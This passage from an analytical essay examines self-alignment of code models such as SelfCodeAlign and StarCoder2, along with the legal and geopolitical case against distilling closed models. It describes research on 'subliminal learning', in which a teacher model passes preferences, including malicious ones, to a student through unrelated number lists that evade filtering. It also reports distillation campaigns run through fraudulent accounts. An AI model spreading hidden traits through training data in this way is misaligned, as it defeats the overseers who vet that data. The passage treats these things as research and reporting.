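StarCoder2-3B had already fallen to 16.5% after the first unfiltered round, so repetition does not explain the initial drop. The same model, starting from the same score, rose to 35.4% after SelfCodeAlign's single round. A lack of correctness checks does not fully explain the difference either, since CodeQwen improved even when trained on responses that had failed their tests. The type of data probably matters more. SelfCodeAlign's examples teach a model to answer varied requests, whereas Song and colleagues trained their models on code samples, in some cases mixed with related prose. A model that already completes code has little to learn from more of its own completions, and it can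 pick up their faults.

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when reviewing generated code stops helping. Suppose that a model writes program *c* for task *x* with probability *p*(*c*|*x*), and a reviewer accepts it with probability *r*(*x*,*c*). The accepted programs then have the distribution

*q*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*|*x*) *r*(*x*,*c*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the share of all the model's programs for that task that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer accepts everything the model tends to write at the same rate, then *r* equals *Z*, the two cancel, and *q* equals *p*. The review has no effect on what the model learns. Song and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model reviews its own work, because its standards change along with its output. Their experiments don't show that external rules are safer, however. The model's own ratings gave the best final HumanEval+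 score for three of the four models.

SelfCodeAlign's filter is only partly external, because a sandbox runs the code but the model writes the tests that decide what passes. In one round of training, CodeQwen or StarCoder2 could learn a mistake, such as counting overlapping substrings, and then write tests based on it in the next. Wei and colleagues did not try a second round, so it is unknown whether the filter would remain reliable.

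Repeated training can work with a stricter check. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games, and kept only those that the game engine could launch without an error. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game that were not in its training data. The share that also matched the brief rose from about 5% to 14%, so the model had learned more than how to avoid crashes.

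Unlike Song and colleagues, the researchers kept the original 111 reference games in the training data and restarted from the base model each round. They also tried a looser check, which accepted 887 of 888 games. After one round with it, the model was neither better nor worse than before. The two precautions therefore probably prevented a collapse, and the strict check probably produced the improvement.

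### Which errors in the tests matter

In the contest experiments, Zhou and colleagues also measured how much improvement is lost when a faulty filter lets through incorrect solutions. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training data, π, while keeping the number of solutions and the set of problems fixed. With only correct solutions, pass@1 rose by 7.39 points. With other mixtures, the gain was close to 7.39π. For example, when half the solutions were correct, pass@1 rose by 3.6 points, compared with about 3.7 expected from the formula.

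Rejecting correct solutions barely affected the score as long as enough remained. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, the score fell by 0.03 points, whereas making a quarter of the training solutions incorrect lowered it by 1.58. If the same holds for SelfCodeAlign, stricter tests would be worthwhile even if they rejected many correct solutions.

Researchers have since tried to improve the tests by training the model to write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learns to write both programs and tests from how they perform against each other, without seeing reference solutions. In one of the paper's examples, one generated test is wrong and another is correct but too easy, the same two faults found in SelfCodeAlign's tests. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan (2026) trains a "Coder" and a "Tester"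 together. The Tester has to write valid tests that can also tell a program from deliberately altered versions of it, which discourages easy tests. Fan reports that this improved code generation by up to 14.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

*BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without tests. The model describes public code in words, tries to rebuild the code from the description alone, and is rewarded for how closely the result matches the original. SelfCodeAlign used people's code only to suggest tasks, whereas BatCoder also judges the answers against it. An already tuned 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.2% to 76.8% on HumanEval+, a gain of six problems, and its score in Ruby rose from 3.1% to 13.0%. However, the reward can undervalue a correct program, which may look quite different from the original.

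### Improvement without any tests

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) keeps the basic design of SelfCodeAlign, in which a model samples several solutions, filters them and trains on those that pass. But Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple found in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) that a model can also improve without a filter for correctness. They had six instruction-tuned models write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained each model on its own solutions. All six improved, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, going from 42.4% to 55.3% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench.

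These models could already follow instructions, so the training must have improved something else. Zhang and colleagues trace the improvement to how a model chooses each token. Several continuations are reasonable at some points in a program, such as when choosing an algorithm, but where only one is right, the model still gives some probability to many wrong ones. Lowering the temperature suppresses the wrong tokens but also reduces variety where it is useful. The team instead excluded unlikely tokens when generating the training solutions, and the trained model learned to avoid them while still varying its approach. At its best temperature setting, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct still scored 11.8 points below the trained version.

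SelfCodeAlign also samples in a way that favours likely tokens, so its models may have benefited from the same effect. But that effect probably explains little of the gain on HumanEval+, because Wei and colleagues had the models pick the most likely token at every step of that test, which already excludes unlikely ones.

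## The case for avoiding closed-model outputs, 2023 to 2026

CodeQwen improved about as much from training on GPT-4o's unchecked answers as on its own tested ones, so the case for avoiding closed models can't rest on test scores alone. BigCode's researchers had other reasons from the start. In August 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues gave four: closed services change and may become unavailable, training on another model's outputs assumes that a more capable model exists, imitation can reinforce hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods with confidence), and OpenAI's terms forbid the practice on some readings. In 2024, Wei and colleagues added that teacher models also make mistakes and that their writing style may be a poor fit for the student model.

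### Depending on a teacher

In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI does not promise to "offer the Services forever or in their current form". This hardly matters to a team that wants to train one model, because once it has saved 74,000 answers, it can train a student model on them even after the teacher model is withdrawn. It is a problem for people who later want to repeat or extend the work, because the service may by then give different answers or none. StarCoder2-15B is a fixed file, so anyone with the hardware can run the pipeline on it again in ten years. That supports using open weights, but not self-generated data in particular, since another teacher model with open weights would last just as long.

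Closed developers have also begun to restrict access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tighter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers had exploited most. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic estimated in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A month later, the Chinese company Z.AI was behind schedule with its next large model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to such safeguards.

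These measures target collection on a much larger scale than anything in SelfCodeAlign. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, about 2,000 times the number of answers that Wei and colleagues took from GPT-4o. A university group would probably go unnoticed. Still, Z.AI's delay illustrates the risk of relying on a competitor's cooperation.

The need for a stronger teacher model was never much of an obstacle for BigCode, since in 2023 GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many HumanEval problems as BigCode's OctoCoder. It is mainly an obstacle for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

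Developers have not needed a closed teacher model since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone train on its outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned this way scored 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the same base model scored 40.2% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This 17-point gap favours training on a teacher's outputs and is much larger than any gap in SelfCodeAlign's comparisons.

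However, an open model used as a teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). It had made a similar accusation soon after DeepSeek released R1. If the accusation is true of R1, a developer who trains on R1's answers is indirectly using OpenAI's, without having broken any agreement.

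### Imitation and hallucination

For the claim about hallucination, Muennighoff and colleagues relied on *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues. That team tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but tests of factual knowledge and programming showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The crowd workers were fooled because the models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without its knowledge.

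A plausible explanation is that a teacher's answers contain facts the student has never learned. The student rarely learns a fact from one example, but from thousands of them it learns to answer every question confidently. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, later found evidence for part of this explanation. Their model learned examples containing new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more about facts it already knew. A model tuned on its own answers should be less exposed to this problem, although StarCoder2's false account of its own `count()` method shows that such a model can still pick up errors from its own answers.

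The 2023 result does not support a general rule against imitation, though. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked well when the training examples concentrated on one kind of task. In OctoPack's own results, WizardCoder, which was trained on OpenAI data, beat OctoCoder at writing code. Imitation later worked on harder problems too, when DeepSeek trained models on far more data and on answers that included the teacher's reasoning. Broad, shallow data and weak base models explain the disappointing early results better than any inherent limit of copying a teacher.

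Unlike general conversation, code can also be checked by running it. If a teacher model invents a library function, the program usually crashes. Testing also addresses the objection that teachers make mistakes, since a developer can run GPT-4o's code in the same sandbox as StarCoder2's. Wei and colleagues did not do this in their comparison, though it could have filtered out the mistakes they mention.

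The argument about a poor fit between teacher and student has more experimental support, but only where the teacher is not much stronger than the student. The closed models that developers most want to copy are usually much stronger than their students.

Imitation can also make a model's output less toxic, as Gudibande and colleagues found with models tuned on ChatGPT's answers, which had copied its caution as well as its style. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both can be true, depending on which answers a developer collects. A training set made up entirely of working code contains no refusals to copy. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct was also trained on such a set, so BigCode's method has no advantage over distillation on this point.

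### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can also pass a preference to its student through data that doesn't mention it. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards.

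Some students became malicious after training on number lists from a teacher that had itself become malicious after training on insecure code. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Filtering doesn't protect against this, because a reader can find nothing wrong with any single example.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the teacher is a slightly modified copy of the student, a small enough training step on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The same outputs carry no such signal for a student built on a different base model.

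So this is not a strong reason for BigCode to avoid GPT-4o, which has nothing to do with StarCoder2. Self-alignment, on the other hand, always uses the same base model as teacher and student. What saves it is that the teacher has not been modified. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives to a text *y*. If the model trains on its own unfiltered samples, then the average direction of the first update is

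Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ denotes the change with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so on average there is nothing to learn. Any lasting change has to come from what the pipeline adds, which is the worked examples in the prompt, the lower temperature and the test filter.

Most of that change is intended. But the 21 worked examples are similar to the instruction to love owls, since they shape the student's training data without appearing in it. An unnoticed quirk in them could spread to the tuned model. *SelfCodeAlign* appeared before this discovery, and Wei and colleagues did not look for such an effect. The risk would be greater if a developer used an already tuned version of the same base model as the teacher, for example by training CodeQwen on answers from Alibaba's chat version.

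### What the terms of service forbid

The legal reason decided how BigCode's researchers classified other people's models. Muennighoff and colleagues quoted OpenAI's ban on using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and conceded that its effect depends on legal interpretation. They still classed WizardCoder, whose weights anyone can download, as non-permissive. Wei and colleagues were less cautious, writing that distilling proprietary models "leads to non-permissive licensing".

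In 2026, OpenAI's European terms for individual users still banned using output to develop competing models, and also banned extracting output by automated means. Its *Business Terms*, for companies and developers, contained the same ban, with exceptions such as classifiers that the customer keeps to itself. Neither set of terms allowed a company to use output to build a public coding assistant that competes with OpenAI's. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's Gemini terms had similar bans in 2025.

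But these terms are contracts, and a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. Under the European terms, a person enters the contract by accepting it or by using the service. Someone who downloads a set of GPT-4 answers from a public website has done neither. OpenAI would also struggle to claim ownership of the answers, because the same terms give the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in them. Even a developer with an OpenAI account might not breach the terms by using the downloaded answers, since the terms define "Output" as what users receive in response to their own input. There is a serious argument that the clause does not cover later users of the data, though a court could read it more broadly.

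The argument is of limited use to BigCode. If Hugging Face or ServiceNow had collected answers from GPT-4 for StarCoder, it would have been OpenAI's customer and bound by the ban. If it had used someone else's collection, its model's legal position would have depended on how that collector obtained the data. OpenAI's past tolerance of such collections gives little assurance, because the terms allow it to enforce a clause later even if it has delayed doing so.

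It is also unclear what counts as competing. StarCoder is free, and a research group could argue that a model of its size takes no business from OpenAI. A company selling an assistant built on the same model would find that harder to argue. BigCode releases its models for others to build on, including commercially, so it has reason to avoid legal doubt that all of those users would inherit. This seems to me the best of the original four reasons, because it holds even if the strict reading of the terms is wrong, as long as a cautious company's lawyers might worry about it.

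### The distillation disputes

When Muennighoff and colleagues wrote, the ban was a clause that few people discussed, but by 2026 governments were in dispute over distillation. That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had traced the companies through technical records and, in Moonshot's case, matched some of those records to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

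The White House responded in April with a memorandum promising to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The same week, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. In July, a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

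In a joint warning on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

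The American response has so far been mostly warnings and technical defences. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation. A bill with support from both parties would have a federal agency write guidance on distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

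None of this makes it illegal to train a small model on published answers. The accusations concern fake accounts, resold access and evasion on an enormous scale, and Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". But developers now have more reason to be able to show where their training data came from. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance made the same decision as BigCode at about the same time. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower.

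### How independent the models are

A developer that avoids closed models during instruction tuning may still depend on them elsewhere, but StarCoder2-15B-Instruct has a strong claim to independence in its instruction data. BigCode published the data from every step along with the base model, so outsiders can trace an exercise in the final set back to the function that inspired it. They don't have to rely on BigCode's word that the data contains no answers from GPT-4.

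StarCoder2-15B-Instruct's licence, BigCode OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but forbids some applications, such as generating malware, and anyone who shares a modified version has to pass these restrictions on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude particular uses. The model is permissive by the looser standard of Muennighoff and colleagues, which requires only that a model's weights be freely accessible and usable commercially.

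The main model in *SelfCodeAlign* is a tuned version of CodeQwen1.5-7B, which Alibaba released under a research licence that excludes commercial use without separate permission. The pipeline is permissive, as Wei and colleagues say, but a company would need Alibaba's permission to sell a service based on the model that produced their main result. Alibaba's licence is a more definite obstacle for such a company than OpenAI's terms would be for someone using a published dataset, because the licence covers the weights themselves.

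CodeQwen is also the weaker case because Alibaba has not disclosed the base model's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it includes answers from closed models. In their comparison of models, Wei and colleagues mark the CodeQwen base as not transparent but their tuned version as transparent, so the "transparent" label can only describe the tuning.

BigCode documented the sources of StarCoder2's training data, but not who wrote each file. Most of the code came from a copy of the Software Heritage archive made in September 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for nine months, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, had been available in some form for more than two years. Closed models therefore almost certainly wrote some of the programs in the archive, and these are not labeled. The seed functions are less likely to contain such code because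 they come from the first version of The Stack, which BigCode collected from repositories active up to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The share of such code was probably still small in 2023, but it has grown quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. They estimated that the share among programmers in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to about 30% by the end of 2024. The share was lower in the other countries they studied, including China, where it was about 12%. The classifier makes mistakes, and it can't identify which model wrote a function or measure how much a programmer changed it. But the estimate is two years old, and coding assistants have since become far more capable and more widely used.

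Training on this code differs from distillation because nobody chose it as a set of model answers, it is mixed with a lot of human work, and programmers have at least decided that it was worth keeping. BigCode also didn't break a contract to obtain it, so the legal reason for avoiding closed models still applies. But it is no longer true that a model trained on public code is free of their influence. A developer could avoid nearly all AI-written code by using only files from before 2021, but the resulting model would lack information about any library released since.
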